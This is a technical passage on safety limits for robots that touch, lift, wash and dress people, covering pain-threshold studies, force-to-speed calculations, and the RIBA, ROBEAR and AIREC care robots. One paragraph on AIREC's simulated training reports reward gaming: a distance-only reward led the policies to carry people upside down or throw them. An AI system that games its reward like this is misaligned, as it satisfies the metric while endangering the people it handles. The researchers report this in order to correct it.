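German accident insurers published recommended limits in 2009, based on a search of medical literature. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, they divided the body into 15 regions. The limits allowed contact to strain the skin and the tissue beneath it, but not to cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton. The insurers treated these numbers as provisional because researchers had measured very little. They paid the university hospital in Mainz to find out how much pressure it takes to cause pain.

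*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014), the final report of that study, describes tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. A machine pushed a square probe with rounded edges, about 1.9 square centimetres in area, against 29 points on the body. At most points the force rose by 5 newtons per second. The participant pressed a button when the pressure turned into barely noticeable pain, and the probe withdrew. The researchers measured each point three times.

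The median participant felt pain at 15 newtons on the jaw muscle, 35 on the breastbone and 58 on the fingertip. People differed widely; on the fingertip, a tenth of them felt pain below 35 newtons and another tenth only above 102. Women's thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's, while age made little difference. In 12,047 presses the team saw 16 small bruises, none of them after the first press at a point. The team concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping a healthy person.

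According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the Mainz measurements provided only the pressure limits for clamping by fairly narrow surfaces. The limits for blunt contact came from the literature and were preliminary. This difference is why the specification can allow a sustained force of 140 newtons on the chest even though the median Mainz participant felt pain on the breastbone at 35 newtons. The Mainz probe was small, and a broad surface spreads the same force over more skin.

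Calling these figures "pain limits" is also slightly misleading. According to Behrens and colleagues, the pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds, so three quarters of people like those in the study would already feel some pain at the limit.

Muttray and colleagues pressed slowly and did not test impacts. Older experiments suggested that tissue tolerates brief loads better, so the specification doubles the slow-pressing limits for contact lasting less than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

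### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot has little control over the force of an impact once it has begun, so designers convert the force limit into a speed limit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains the reasoning using a model of two masses joined by a spring. The spring represents the soft tissue, and the masses are the effective masses of the robot arm and the body part, meaning the mass each presents in the direction of the collision.

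Suppose a robot of effective mass m_robot, moving at speed v, hits a body part of effective mass m_body that is at rest. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, and at that moment both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed:

v_common = m_robot × v / (m_robot + m_body)

The kinetic energy that has disappeared by then has gone into compressing the tissue:

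½ m_robot v² − ½ (m_robot + m_body) v_common² = ½ μ v²

Here μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses:

1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

For a brief impact on the chest, the force limit is 280 newtons, twice 140. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. For a 10-kilogram robot, the reduced mass is 8 kilograms and the permitted speed is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second. At that speed, the chest compresses by 11 millimetres and the force peaks after about 28 milliseconds. An arm that slows at 10 metres per second squared would need 63 milliseconds to stop from that speed, so braking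 after contact is too late to prevent the peak.

A hand caught against a table cannot recoil, so the model treats it as infinitely heavy, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's 10 kilograms. The force limit is now the sustained one, 140 newtons, and the hand's stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre. The permitted speed is 140 / √(10 × 75,000), or about 0.16 metres per second.

The speed in the formula is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. If someone walks at 1.6 metres per second into the same 10-kilogram arm while it is standing still, the model predicts a force on the chest of about 715 newtons, which no limit on the robot's speed can prevent.

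### Contact area, robot mass and clamping

The same force does more harm through a small surface. A force of 100 newtons exerts a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 20 square centimetres of padding, but 200 through a corner of half a square centimetre. A smooth arm that is within the limits may therefore exceed them when it has a gripper or holds a screwdriver. Muttray and colleagues report that some companies rounded the sharp edges on their tools after hearing the early results, which is cheap and doesn't slow the robot down.

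The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The specification's estimate is the mass of the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts, which gives 5.5 kilograms for an unloaded Franka arm, a common research robot. The actual effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the estimate usually makes the robot move more slowly than necessary. In some postures, however, the effective mass is higher than the estimate, so the calculated speed is too high.

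Clamping exposes a more serious problem. The specification lowers the force limit for a sustained push, but its speed formula still uses the ordinary effective mass of the body part, as if it could move away. The resulting speed is too high by this factor:

√(1 + m_robot / m_body)

The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms. With a 10-kilogram robot, a clamped forearm would receive 2.4 times the permitted force. For the chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kilograms, the factor is only 1.1. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body part as immovable wherever clamping is possible. Even this approach leaves out the force from the motors, which keep pushing until the robot stops.

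### Experiments with real impacts

Behrens and colleagues wanted to replace the preliminary limits with measured ones. They tested 112 adults of working age at 28 points on the body, leaving out the neck muscle because doctors feared that a blow there could damage nerves. They applied slow pressure with a hand-cranked device similar to the one in Mainz, and impacts with a swinging pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms. They raised the pendulum's speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the participant said it hurt. Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

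The pendulum and the press carried either a metal probe like the Mainz one or a foam disc 3 centimetres across. The team used about 29,000 measurements to propose limits at the 75th percentile for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. The table compares some of their limits for the foam disc with the 75th percentile of the Mainz forces.

| Point on the body | Slow press, Mainz probe (N) | Slow press, foam disc (N) | Impact, foam disc (N) | Impact divided by slow press, foam disc |
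|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 27 | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Breastbone | 49 | 80 | 110 | 1.4 |
| Abdomen | 36 | 60 | 90 | 1.5 |
| Shoulder muscle | 53 | 100 | 110 | 1.1 |
| Back of the hand | 56 | 150 | 250 | 1.7 |
| Fingertip | 80 | 150 | 390 | 2.6 |
| Thigh | 75 | 140 | 200 | 1.4 |

Doubling the force limit for brief impacts is about right on average but is a poor rule for any particular place on the body. Across all the points, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in a slow press, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. Doubling the limit for the shoulder muscle would allow far too much force. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a more recent trial of impacts, also gives a typical ratio of about two, but limited time and money meant that it tested only two places on the body.

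Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, because a pressure limit then allows twice the force. In the table, the foam disc has nearly four times the area of the Mainz probe, but people tolerated only about twice the force. The comparison is rough, because the two studies tested different people and foam is softer than the probe, but it suggests that designers should not count on the full benefit of a larger surface.

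The proposed limits would slow some robots considerably. The speed in the chest example falls from 0.63 to 0.25 metres per second with the proposed limit of 110 newtons for an impact on the breastbone. Only 20 people took part in the breastbone impact tests, and the statistical uncertainty runs from 81 to 138 newtons, but even 138 is less than half of the specification's 280. For a clamped hand, the proposed limits of 120 to 160 newtons are close to the existing 140.

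Behrens and colleagues also doubt the pressures reported from Mainz. They repeated the slow presses with the same kind of probe on a control group of 11 people, and the Mainz peak pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. On the abdomen, the Mainz 90th percentile was 335 newtons per square centimetre, although the corresponding force was only 47 newtons over a probe of about 1.9 square centimetres.

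The sensor film did not cover the corners of the probe, where pressure tends to be highest, so the Mainz team had to estimate the pressure there. Behrens and colleagues also had to estimate it, but used a different method. They tested a small group, but their results were much closer to those of *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019), which tested 90 Korean men at 15 points. The existing pressure limits may therefore be too lenient, and a new measurement with a film that covers the whole probe would help settle whether they are.

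### Pain, injury and the people nobody tested

Pain is a useful limit only if it comes well before injury. According to Behrens and colleagues, early experiments with volunteers suggest that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load that first causes pain. Their own tests caused no injuries. Tripling their breastbone limit of 110 newtons gives 330, so an impact at the specification's 280 newtons would hurt many healthy adults but probably not bruise them. The evidence for the factor of three is weak, because only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people.

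The evidence is even weaker for the people a care robot would handle. The Mainz team excluded pregnant women, people with brittle bones, a skin disease, a clotting disorder or chronic pain, and people taking blood thinners or painkillers. Nobody under 18 took part. The team stated that the results do not carry over to people who are ill. They also did not test the eyes, the larynx or women's breasts.

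Those exclusions were necessary to protect the volunteers, but they leave out many hospital patients. The finding that age hardly affects pain offers little reassurance, because an 85-year-old may still bruise or break a bone at a much lower force than a student. Someone who has lost feeling in a limb may not feel the pain that would warn them of injury. A child is smaller and lighter, so the effective mass and stiffness in the formula would both differ.

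Later experiments have not filled this gap. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) measured when pain began and the most that people could bear, but all 40 participants were healthy men. Testing frail people until it hurts would be hard to justify, so researchers could instead record the forces that experienced carers use and check the skin afterwards, or lower the limits by a margin based on what doctors know about fragile skin and bone. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that acceptable limits depend on the person and the situation, and that contact near a premature baby's head or airway, for example, needs evidence specific to that vulnerability.

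### Are the limits too strict?

The pain limits are more practical than most of the safety evidence for robots because an engineer can test a robot against them. The engineer places a sensor with the right stiffness where a person might be, measures the force and pressure when the robot hits it, and checks whether both are within the limits. A few dozen such measurements can cover the worst postures and speeds of a fixed task, whereas showing that a camera system reliably detects people could take tens of millions of approaches. The limits also seem to leave healthy adults some margin before injury.

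People in industry complain that the pain limits make robots too slow to be worth buying. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effect for the Franka arm. If the arm could tell which part of the body it might hit, and nothing could trap the person, it could move at about 1.5 metres per second near someone's chest. If it might hit any part of the body, the limit for the face applies everywhere, and the speed falls to 0.15 metres per second. If it might also clamp someone, the speed falls to 0.10 metres per second.

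Part of this slowness comes from poor perception. A camera that could tell a chest from a face would allow a much faster arm, but the camera would then perform a safety function, and a single mistake could send the arm towards a face at ten times the permitted speed. It is easier to remove places where a hand could get trapped or to keep the arm below head height, since neither change depends on recognising anything.

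Behrens and colleagues ask whether standards should allow slightly more severe contact, such as a level just below the onset of bruising. The permitted speed is proportional to the force, so tripling the force limit would triple the speed. Accepting harder contact in return for more speed may be reasonable for a healthy worker who might get an occasional knock. It would be much harder to defend in a nursing home, where residents bruise more easily and have not chosen to work with robots.

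### Why a collision limit does not tell a robot how to hold someone

All of these limits concern accidental contact, but physically handling a person involves much longer contact. In the Mainz study, the force rose by 5 newtons per second, so the median press on the breastbone lasted 7 seconds, and the highest threshold, 161 newtons on the shin, took about half a minute to reach. Such tests cannot show what happens when a robot's forearm supports someone's back for ten minutes. Zanella and colleagues note that prolonged or repeated contact can strain tissue, muscles and joints in ways that existing standards do not address.

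The Mainz bruises appeared only after the second or a later press. Muttray and colleagues reasoned that a worker would hardly ever be clamped in the same place twice in quick succession. A care robot that helps a resident out of bed and onto the toilet several times a day, however, would press on the same places each time.

The direction of the force also matters. Both teams pushed straight into the skin, and the slow-press device that Behrens and colleagues used could not measure sideways force. Washing drags across the skin, and lifting can pull it sideways or twist a shoulder. Even so, the Mainz team saw 12 slight grazes on healthy people, which they attributed to the probe shearing the skin.

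Researchers who need a force limit for care work have had to improvise one. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot washing a person in bed. The researchers multiplied the slow-press limits of Behrens and colleagues by 0.35, which gave 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen. One control program completed 102 of 140 attempts, but only 79 of those stayed within the force limits and touched the right part of the body. The lower limits are a sensible precaution, but the researchers chose the factor of 0.35 without basing it on measurements from patients.

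A lower limit can also make a hold less secure. Suppose a robot grips a wet forearm from both sides to hold up a weight of 30 newtons, and the coefficient of friction is 0.3. The force it needs on each side is:

N = 30 / (2 × 0.3) = 50 newtons

A grip of 35 newtons can support only 21 newtons, so the arm slips. Squeezing harder would exceed the limit. A carer would instead put a hand under the forearm, which supports the weight without squeezing.

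## Lifting and turning a person: from RIBA to AIREC

Two Japanese research groups have built robots that put their arms under a person and lift, much as a carer does. Care staff in Japan make an average of about 40 such lifts a day, and the work is a major cause of lower back pain, according to RIKEN's *The strong robot with the gentle touch* (2015). RIKEN, a national research institute, built RIBA, RIBA-II and ROBEAR with a rubber manufacturer. Waseda University in Tokyo leads the ongoing development of AIREC.

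### The forces in a lift

Holding up a person of 60 kilograms takes a force equal to their weight:

W = 60 × 9.81 ≈ 590 newtons

This is more than four times the 140 newtons that the collision limits allow for a sustained push on the chest, and exceeds the limit for every other single part of the body. The pressure can still be low. If two padded forearms each support the person over 350 square centimetres, the average pressure is 590 / 700, or about 0.8 newtons per square centimetre, whereas the median volunteer in Mainz felt pain on the breastbone at about 18 newtons per square centimetre.

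However, the pressure can be much higher than average where a hard edge presses on the body. If a third of the person's weight rested on a ridge of 10 square centimetres, the pressure there would be about 20 newtons per square centimetre, although the total load on the arms would be the same. A robot that measures only the total load would not detect this, so it needs touch sensors spread over its arms.

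The person can also slide. On a surface tilted at an angle θ, a body starts to slip when tan θ exceeds the coefficient of friction. With the coefficient of 0.3 from the wet-forearm example, slipping starts at 17 degrees. At 30 degrees, the person would slide about 30 centimetres in the first half second. The friction that prevents sliding also pulls on the skin. At 15 degrees, a force of about 150 newtons acts along the skin, which may be enough to tear it in a very old person. Carers reduce both problems by putting one arm behind the back and the other under the knees, so that the body settles between them and depends less on friction.

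### RIBA, RIBA-II and ROBEAR

RIBA, which RIKEN presented in 2009, followed a path its engineers had set in advance. They specified several arm postures, and the software filled in the motion between them. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes RIBA and similar robots of the time as semi-autonomous. A carer did parts of the job by hand, such as lifting the person's legs, and adjusted the motion to suit the person's height.

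A person never lies in exactly the same position twice, so a fixed path would press on slightly different places each time. According to KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded research, RIBA's arms had touch sensors over a wide area, and the software used them to adjust the path during the lift to avoid hurting the person's skin. The team tested these adjustments on a life-size dummy. The sensors also let the operator give instructions by touching the robot. *Realization and Safety Measures of Patient Transfer by Nursing-Care Assistant Robot RIBA* (Mukai, Hirano and colleagues, 2011) reports that RIBA moved a human being from a bed to a wheelchair and back.

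RIBA could not pick anyone up from a futon on the floor, which is the most strenuous lift for carers. RIKEN's *RIBA-II, the next generation care-giving robot* (2011) introduced a successor with extra joints in its base and lower back. It could crouch, lift a person of up to 80 kilograms from the floor and put them in a wheelchair.

RIBA-II's sensors were sheets of rubber. Those on the chest and one side of the arms measured the force between the robot and the person it held, and those on the other side of the arms took the operator's commands. Simpler sensors in the hands and on the base detected contact with people or obstacles. RIKEN wrote that the robot could quickly work out a person's weight from touch alone, "guaranteeing patient safety". "Guaranteeing" is too strong, because a correct weight does not show whether the skin is stretching or a shoulder is twisting.

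ROBEAR, announced in February 2015, weighed 140 kilograms, compared with 230 for RIBA-II. Its motors drove the joints through very low gear ratios, so the control system could respond quickly and a push on the arm could turn the joint backwards. This second property, called backdrivability, makes an arm more compliant than a stiff, highly geared one. Each arm combined three kinds of force-related sensor, including torque sensors and the rubber skin.

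Making a lifting robot lighter makes it easier to tip over. A robot holding someone in front of it stays upright only if:

m_robot × b > m_person × x

Here x is how far the person's centre of mass is in front of the robot's front wheels, and b is how far the robot's own centre of mass is behind them. With a 60-kilogram person 40 centimetres in front, RIBA-II's centre of mass would need to be at least 10 centimetres behind the wheels and ROBEAR's at least 17. ROBEAR therefore extended its legs for a lift and retracted them to pass through a doorway.

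ROBEAR could also help a person to stand up, which needs less force but more judgement. The robot has to supply the force that the person's legs do not, but it cannot measure the person's effort directly. It gives too little support if it overestimates that effort, and disturbs the person's own movement if it underestimates it. *Development of High-functionality Nursing-care Assistant Robot ROBEAR for Patient-transfer and Standing Assistance* (Jiang, Hirano and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on both standing and transfers.

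### Why the RIBA line did not become a product

RIKEN blamed "functional limitations" for keeping the first RIBA off the market. In 2011 its partner, Tokai Rubber Industries, planned to start selling robots like RIBA-II soon. RIKEN wrote in both 2011 and 2015 that no care facility was using a robot for this kind of lift. The joint research centre closed at the end of March 2015, about five weeks after the ROBEAR announcement, and the project at RIKEN ended with it. Toshiharu Mukai, the project's leader, moved to Meijo University.

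RIKEN's notice gives no reason for the closure, but the economics were clearly difficult. *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (2024), a study of a nursing humanoid, notes that robots of this type tend to be large, heavy and expensive because they need powerful motors and a base that will not tip over. They also needed a carer to prepare the person and guide the lift. A care home would have paid for a very expensive machine that reduced the strain on its staff's backs but saved them little time, and simpler equipment could already reduce that strain.

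### AIREC sits a mannequin up

AIREC ("AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care") is a two-armed humanoid on a wheeled base. Its developers want one robot to do housework, nursing and medical tasks. Reuters' *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the 150-kilogram robot put one hand on the knee of a researcher from the Waseda laboratory and the other on his shoulder, then rolled him onto his side. Carers use this movement to change nappies and prevent bedsores.

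A demonstration on a colleague is weak evidence of reliability. In *Deep Predictive Learning with Proprioceptive and Visual Attention*, Miyake, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a related movement more systematically, raising a mannequin from lying to sitting. An operator wearing motion sensors first steered the robot through the movement nine times. The robot's right hand steadied the mannequin's legs while its left slid between the neck and the bed, and then the left arm lifted. A neural network trained on these recordings predicted the next camera image, joint angles and joint torques 20 times a second, and the robot moved to the predicted angles.

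While reaching, the robot's hand has to avoid pushing the mannequin's head or shoulder, but while lifting, it has to push firmly. The researchers counted a reach as successful only if the torque at the left wrist stayed below 1 newton metre, and a lift only if the torque rose above that level and the mannequin's posture changed. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials at bed heights from the training data and in 27 of 30 at new heights. A simpler network without the part that weighed the joint and torque readings failed every time, usually by hitting the mannequin's head.

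The result shows that a robot can learn from very few examples when to switch from gentle to firm contact. But the mannequin weighed 8 kilograms and took about 30 newtons to raise, which is much too small a load to show that the robot could sit a person up. A 60-kilogram woman's head, arms and trunk weigh perhaps 40 kilograms, and a hand near the top of her back would have to carry about half of that, or 200 newtons. On the stiffer of the robot's two settings, the hand gave way by 1 centimetre for every 8 newtons, so under 200 newtons it would sag by 25 centimetres unless the controller compensated.

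### Turning people instead of mannequins

Before AIREC can turn a person from their back onto their side, it has to locate the person's joints from very close range. In *Automated Repositioning from Supine to Lateral with a Humanoid Robot*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues (2025) combined a wide-angle camera with a depth camera to estimate the joint positions in three dimensions. Their software treated the surface of the body against the bed as part of a cone and calculated how the shoulder and knee would move as the cone rolled. In every test with mannequins of different shapes, the robot lifted one side of the body by more than 48 degrees.

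The team also calculated when each hand should push. If the robot turns the bent knee first, the hips start to rotate, and the hand at the shoulder then needs less force. This helps because it is best not to push hard on a frail shoulder.

Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues, in *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, then repeated the movement on seven people in their twenties to sixties. The robot had turned all six mannequins in this study. With people, they planned to compare pushing the knee and shoulder at the same time with turning the knee 15 or 30 degrees first, but they abandoned the simultaneous push because some participants reported pain.

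Participants reported problems that the tests with mannequins had not shown. The robot's fingers caught on the shoulder as its hand slid underneath, which hurt. One participant disliked having the shoulder rotated while the robot was pressing it down, and another wanted the knee pushed further inward. The robot could still complete the turn despite these problems. Nurses and other healthcare professionals who took part added that people who need frequent turning often have fragile skin or contractures, which are joints that no longer bend or straighten fully.

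The researchers proposed covering the hand with a low-friction material and sliding it in from the side. This should make insertion more comfortable, but a slippery hand is worse at holding the person once it has to support their weight. A better hand might be smooth while it slides in and then use its shape to hold the body.

Someone also has to keep the patient on their side afterwards, for example while a nurse washes their back. Hinrichs, Seibert and colleagues, in *A Robotic System to Anchor a Patient in a Lateral Position*, used a robot arm for this but had a nurse control it remotely, because they considered the situation too complex for the robot to manage alone.

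### Artificial limbs for testing

Developers need a way to test these robots that reveals more than a mannequin, which can't report pain, without risking injury to a patient. The shoulder is a good place to start because robots hold it, or reach under it, when they dress, turn and lift people. It is also complicated, because the upper arm rotates in its socket while the shoulder blade moves up, down and around the ribs. A safe limit for one person may be painful for someone who has had a stroke.

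Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, built a motorised artificial shoulder that reproduces these movements and can imitate many patients. The researchers enter a range of motion, and the device resists when a robot pushes the arm beyond it:

τ = −k × θ

Here τ is the resisting torque, k the stiffness of the simulated tissue and θ the angle beyond the limit. Within the permitted range, the resistance is zero. A robot can therefore practise on a simulated stiff shoulder, make a mistake and try again, while the device records how far the robot moved the joint.

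In tests, a Franka arm could distinguish four ranges of motion, and it lifted the artificial shoulder from beneath the armpit, as carers do in some transfers. The device produced the intended torque with an error of 0.02 to 0.09 newton metres, which is accurate enough to show when the shoulder has moved far past its limit. At the softest setting, however, a shoulder 10 degrees past its limit should produce only about 0.09 newton metres, so the error could hide a small overshoot.

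The device's shoulder-blade mechanism can sustain a force of only 30 newtons, about a twentieth of a 60-kilogram person's weight, and some of its parts bent under high loads. The device is too bulky for cameras to recognise as a human shoulder, and it does not reproduce skin that might catch or tear. It can test whether a robot stays within a joint's range of motion, but not whether the robot can lift someone comfortably. *Manip4Care*, a 2025 study of robots that reposition limbs, also had few established methods to draw on. It found that earlier work had mostly relied on exoskeletons or on robots that people operated.

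### From the bed to a wheelchair

In November 2026 Miller and colleagues reported that AIREC had moved a medical mannequin from a hospital bed to a wheelchair without human help during the transfer. They believe it is the first humanoid to do this. The robot reached under the mannequin, lifted it, turned 90 degrees, lowered it into the seat and withdrew its arms.

The researchers trained the control program by trial and error in simulation, where it earned points for getting closer to a goal. When the points depended on distance alone, only one of five training runs succeeded at the longer of two transfer tasks. Of the other four, one carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, two threw them overhead and one flipped them through a full circle.

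Miller and colleagues solved this by matching points on the robot's body to points on the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. They then multiplied the points for transport by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3) / s))

Here d is the largest distance, in metres, between the hands or lower arms and their matching points on the body, and s sets how sharply the gate closes. When the arms stay close, the gate is near 1 and moving the person earns points. If the program throws the person, d grows and the points disappear. Giving the program a rough path for the body to follow, which it could later depart from, helped it avoid obstacles. With these changes, the program carried the person in much the same way in every run.

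In simulation, the program adapted to bodies weighing 11 to 33 kilograms. When the researchers trained it with random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the chest, meant to imitate spasms, it developed a tighter hold, with one hand wrapped over the shoulder.

The physical robot could not react to what the mannequin did. The researchers recorded successful movements from the simulation and replayed them on AIREC at a third of the speed. They had to position the bed, wheelchair and mannequin to match the simulation. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall but weighed only 15 kilograms, and they had loosely tied its wrists together and its knees together. Even then, the same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and Miller and colleagues do not give a success rate.

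The robot is also too weak to lift most adults. Its motors limit it to about 35 kilograms. Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50-kilogram person half a metre away would take 375 newton metres at each shoulder, while the motors are rated for 220. Their figure appears to put the person's whole weight on each arm:

(50 + 25) × 10 × 0.5 = 375

The 25 is the mass of the robot's own arm in kilograms, and the 10 is gravitational acceleration, rounded. If the two arms shared the person's weight equally, each shoulder would need about 250 newton metres. This is still above the rating, but much closer to it, and stronger motors already exist.

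Perception and touch are the harder problems. The robot relied on carefully measured positions instead of locating the person for itself, and Miller and colleagues call touch sensing over the whole body essential for future versions. RIBA could already adjust its path by touch, so the 2026 transfer was behind it in that respect, although it no longer needed a carer to lift the legs.

AIREC remains a research project at the end of 2026. Its first five-year phase ended in November 2025, and reviewers for the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) gave it the grade S, for results beyond what they had expected. They judged the results against the project's own plan and did not assess whether the robot was ready for patients. JST has since selected a new AIREC project under Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda. Japan's Cabinet Office lists it among 14 projects chosen from 53 applications. The three largest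 each have a budget of 3 billion yen over five years.

Shigeki Sugano, who led the first phase, set out an earlier plan in *Smart Robot that is Close to One Person for a Lifetime*. It aimed for trials in homes and care facilities by 2030, with tasks such as walking assistance and bed baths, but listed transfer support among the technologies for 2050.

### Stopping in the middle of a lift

AIREC stops itself when it is in danger of tipping over. The software tracks the point on the floor where the combined effect of the robot's weight and motion acts, and triggers an emergency stop if that point leaves a square 12 centimetres wide. A steady sideways force F at height h moves the point by:

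shift = F × h / W

W is the combined weight of the robot and the person. For a 150-kilogram robot holding a 50-kilogram person, a force of about 120 newtons at a height of 1 metre would move the point 6 centimetres, from the middle of the square to its edge. A relative who leaned on the robot, or a patient who grabbed the bed rail, could easily exert that much force.

The robot also stops suddenly when a joint exceeds its rated torque or strays too far from its commanded position. These stops happened most often during the most delicate part of the transfer, when AIREC was lowering the mannequin into the wheelchair and the robot's joints were close to their limits. The researchers could not eliminate them.

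With a mannequin this is a nuisance, but a person would be left suspended, like the woman in the bedroom example. She could slip even with the robot's joints locked, and if she had a spasm, the arms would not give way or tighten. Staff would have to take her weight from an awkward position around a 150-kilogram machine, which is the strain the robot was supposed to remove.

If a fault occurred early in the transfer, the robot could lower her onto the bed, and near the end it could lower her onto the chair. In between, neither may be beneath her, so the robot would need enough reserve power, sensing and control to keep holding her securely until help arrived. A human operator is not a reliable backup. When an expert tried to lift the same mannequin by remote control, it slipped faster than the expert could respond.

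### Why ordinary hoists are safer

An ordinary patient hoist avoids most of these problems because it needs neither perception nor dexterity. A carer rolls the person onto one side, tucks a fabric sling underneath, rolls them back and attaches the straps. A motor raises the sling, the carer steers the hoist to the chair, and the motor lowers the sling. The sling spreads the load and surrounds the body, so the person cannot easily slide out. If the power fails, a typical hoist holds its load, and the carer can usually lower it by hand. Stopping in the middle of a lift is unpleasant, but it is much closer to a safe state in a hoist than in a robot's arms.

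A carer using a hoist still has to do the difficult handling, which includes turning the person, checking the skin, freeing a trapped arm and noticing pain, and this takes time. Miller and colleagues point out that staff shortages and time pressure lead carers to lift people by hand despite the known risks. They also argue that one humanoid could do many different jobs and accompany a person to places where a hoist cannot go, such as an aircraft. These are good reasons to continue the research, but a hoist is still far better than a robot for lifting an adult from a bed.

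Some researchers have kept the hoist's fixed path and strong frame. *A Two Degrees-of-Freedom Floor-Based Robot for Transfer and Rehabilitation Applications* (2025) presents a machine that supports a person as they stand up, or lifts their whole weight if they cannot. The prototype raised and lowered weight plates totalling up to 96 kilograms at more than 3 centimetres per second, but for safety its developers did not lift any people. They say it can lift patients of up to 200 kilograms, though their tests showed that part of the frame needed thicker tubes for such loads.

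Another approach is to let a robot operate the lifting equipment. In *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends*, a humanoid operates the Hug, a commercial transfer aid that normally needs a carer, so the robot never bears the person's weight. The robot can therefore be smaller and lighter, and a software fault is less likely to cause a fall. *CART-MPC* (2025) studies robots that help with a sling hoist, including tying the straps. Straps change shape when a robot pulls them, so tying them takes a lot of dexterity, but a failed knot is harmless if someone checks it before the lift.

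Some Japanese developers are leaving the lifting to people for now. The Korean newspaper Financial News reported in October 2026 on a care robot that shook out a T-shirt and spread it on the floor. The robot's developers want robots to take over jobs that care staff do not have to do themselves.

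## Washing, dressing and feeding people: the laboratory studies

Washing an arm or pulling up a sleeve takes much less force than lifting a person. A robot that fails at these jobs usually leaves its user wet or half dressed, whereas a failed lift can drop them. Researchers have therefore tested washing, dressing and feeding robots on people as well as on mannequins, though most of these people were young and healthy.

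### Washing a forearm from start to finish

In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) describe a robot they built that washes, rinses and dries the forearm of someone lying in bed. They know of no earlier robot that did all three by itself.

A depth camera above the bed locates the person's joints, and the robot moves its tool over the forearm. Cameras on the robot's arm then take a colour picture and a thermal one. Wet skin looks much like dry skin in the colour picture, but water at room temperature shows up cold in the thermal one. A trained network takes about three seconds to label each part of the picture as background, dry skin, soap or water. Its score is the area that both the network and a person marked as wet, divided by the area that either marked as wet. A colour-only network scored 75 per cent, and the final version, with thermal pictures and a better training method,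 scored 89 per cent.

For washing, the software selects the dry skin, draws a path across it and uses the depth readings to turn that path into positions in space. These steps all depend on detection. Once the sponge touches the arm, the cameras are little help, because the tool covers the skin it is washing and a picture does not show how hard it is pressing. Even a small error in the arm's estimated height could make a stiff tool press much too hard.

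Once it registers contact, RABBIT's controller therefore gives force priority over the planned height, while still following the path along the arm. In simplified form, it adjusts its push by:

correction = K × (desired force − measured force)

K sets how strongly the controller reacts. If the person's arm is higher than the camera indicated, the measured force rises above the desired force, the correction becomes negative and the tool backs off. The controller repeats this 1,000 times a second. The tool's sponge also sits on a plate hung from four soft springs, which give way and tilt before the controller reacts. This helps because the force sensors in the robot's fingers are cheap and rather noisy.

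Force control corrects errors only in the direction of the push. RABBIT locates the person's joints once, at the start, so if she slid her arm 5 centimetres sideways during a stroke, the tool would continue along the old path and might slip off her arm. A controller set to maintain a steady force could then keep lowering the tool until it reached the mattress or her hip, unless its programmers had limited how far it could travel.

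Detection becomes useful again when the tool lifts off the skin. The robot takes a new picture to find the soap and rinses it away in long strokes, then takes another to find the water. It pats the skin dry because rubbing can damage fragile skin. The robot can easily end contact in this task because the mattress supports the person's arm. A robot that had raised the arm to wash underneath would have to lower it before letting go.

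Twelve people tried RABBIT, each in ten trials. Eleven had no mobility limitations and were 24 years old on average. The researchers had them practise letting their arms go limp, and adjusted the force beforehand if anyone found it uncomfortable. The average comfort rating for the complete wash was 4.83 out of 5.

The twelfth participant, aged 45, had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. This person's arm lay palm down, which the researchers had not prepared for, but the robot still completed all three tasks. The participant complained mainly about soap and water left under the arm, where the robot could not reach.

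### What the sleeve and the robot's own arm hide

As a robot pulls a sleeve up a person's arm, the cloth covers more of the arm, so the camera provides less information just as the sleeve reaches the elbow, where it is most likely to catch. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, combined vision with force, since a rising pull can reveal a snag that the cloth hides from the camera. They first trained a network in simulation to pull a sleeve up a motionless arm, then refined it with recordings from 192 trials on eight people who moved their arms, adding the force measured at the robot's hand.

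In simulated tests, the combined method covered 64 per cent of the upper arm on average, compared with 44 per cent when the network was refined with vision alone. The researchers then ran 264 trials on twelve people aged 21 to 39, using everyday clothes with long, narrow sleeves. In the 168 trials that used the new method, the robot covered 85 per cent of the whole arm on average.

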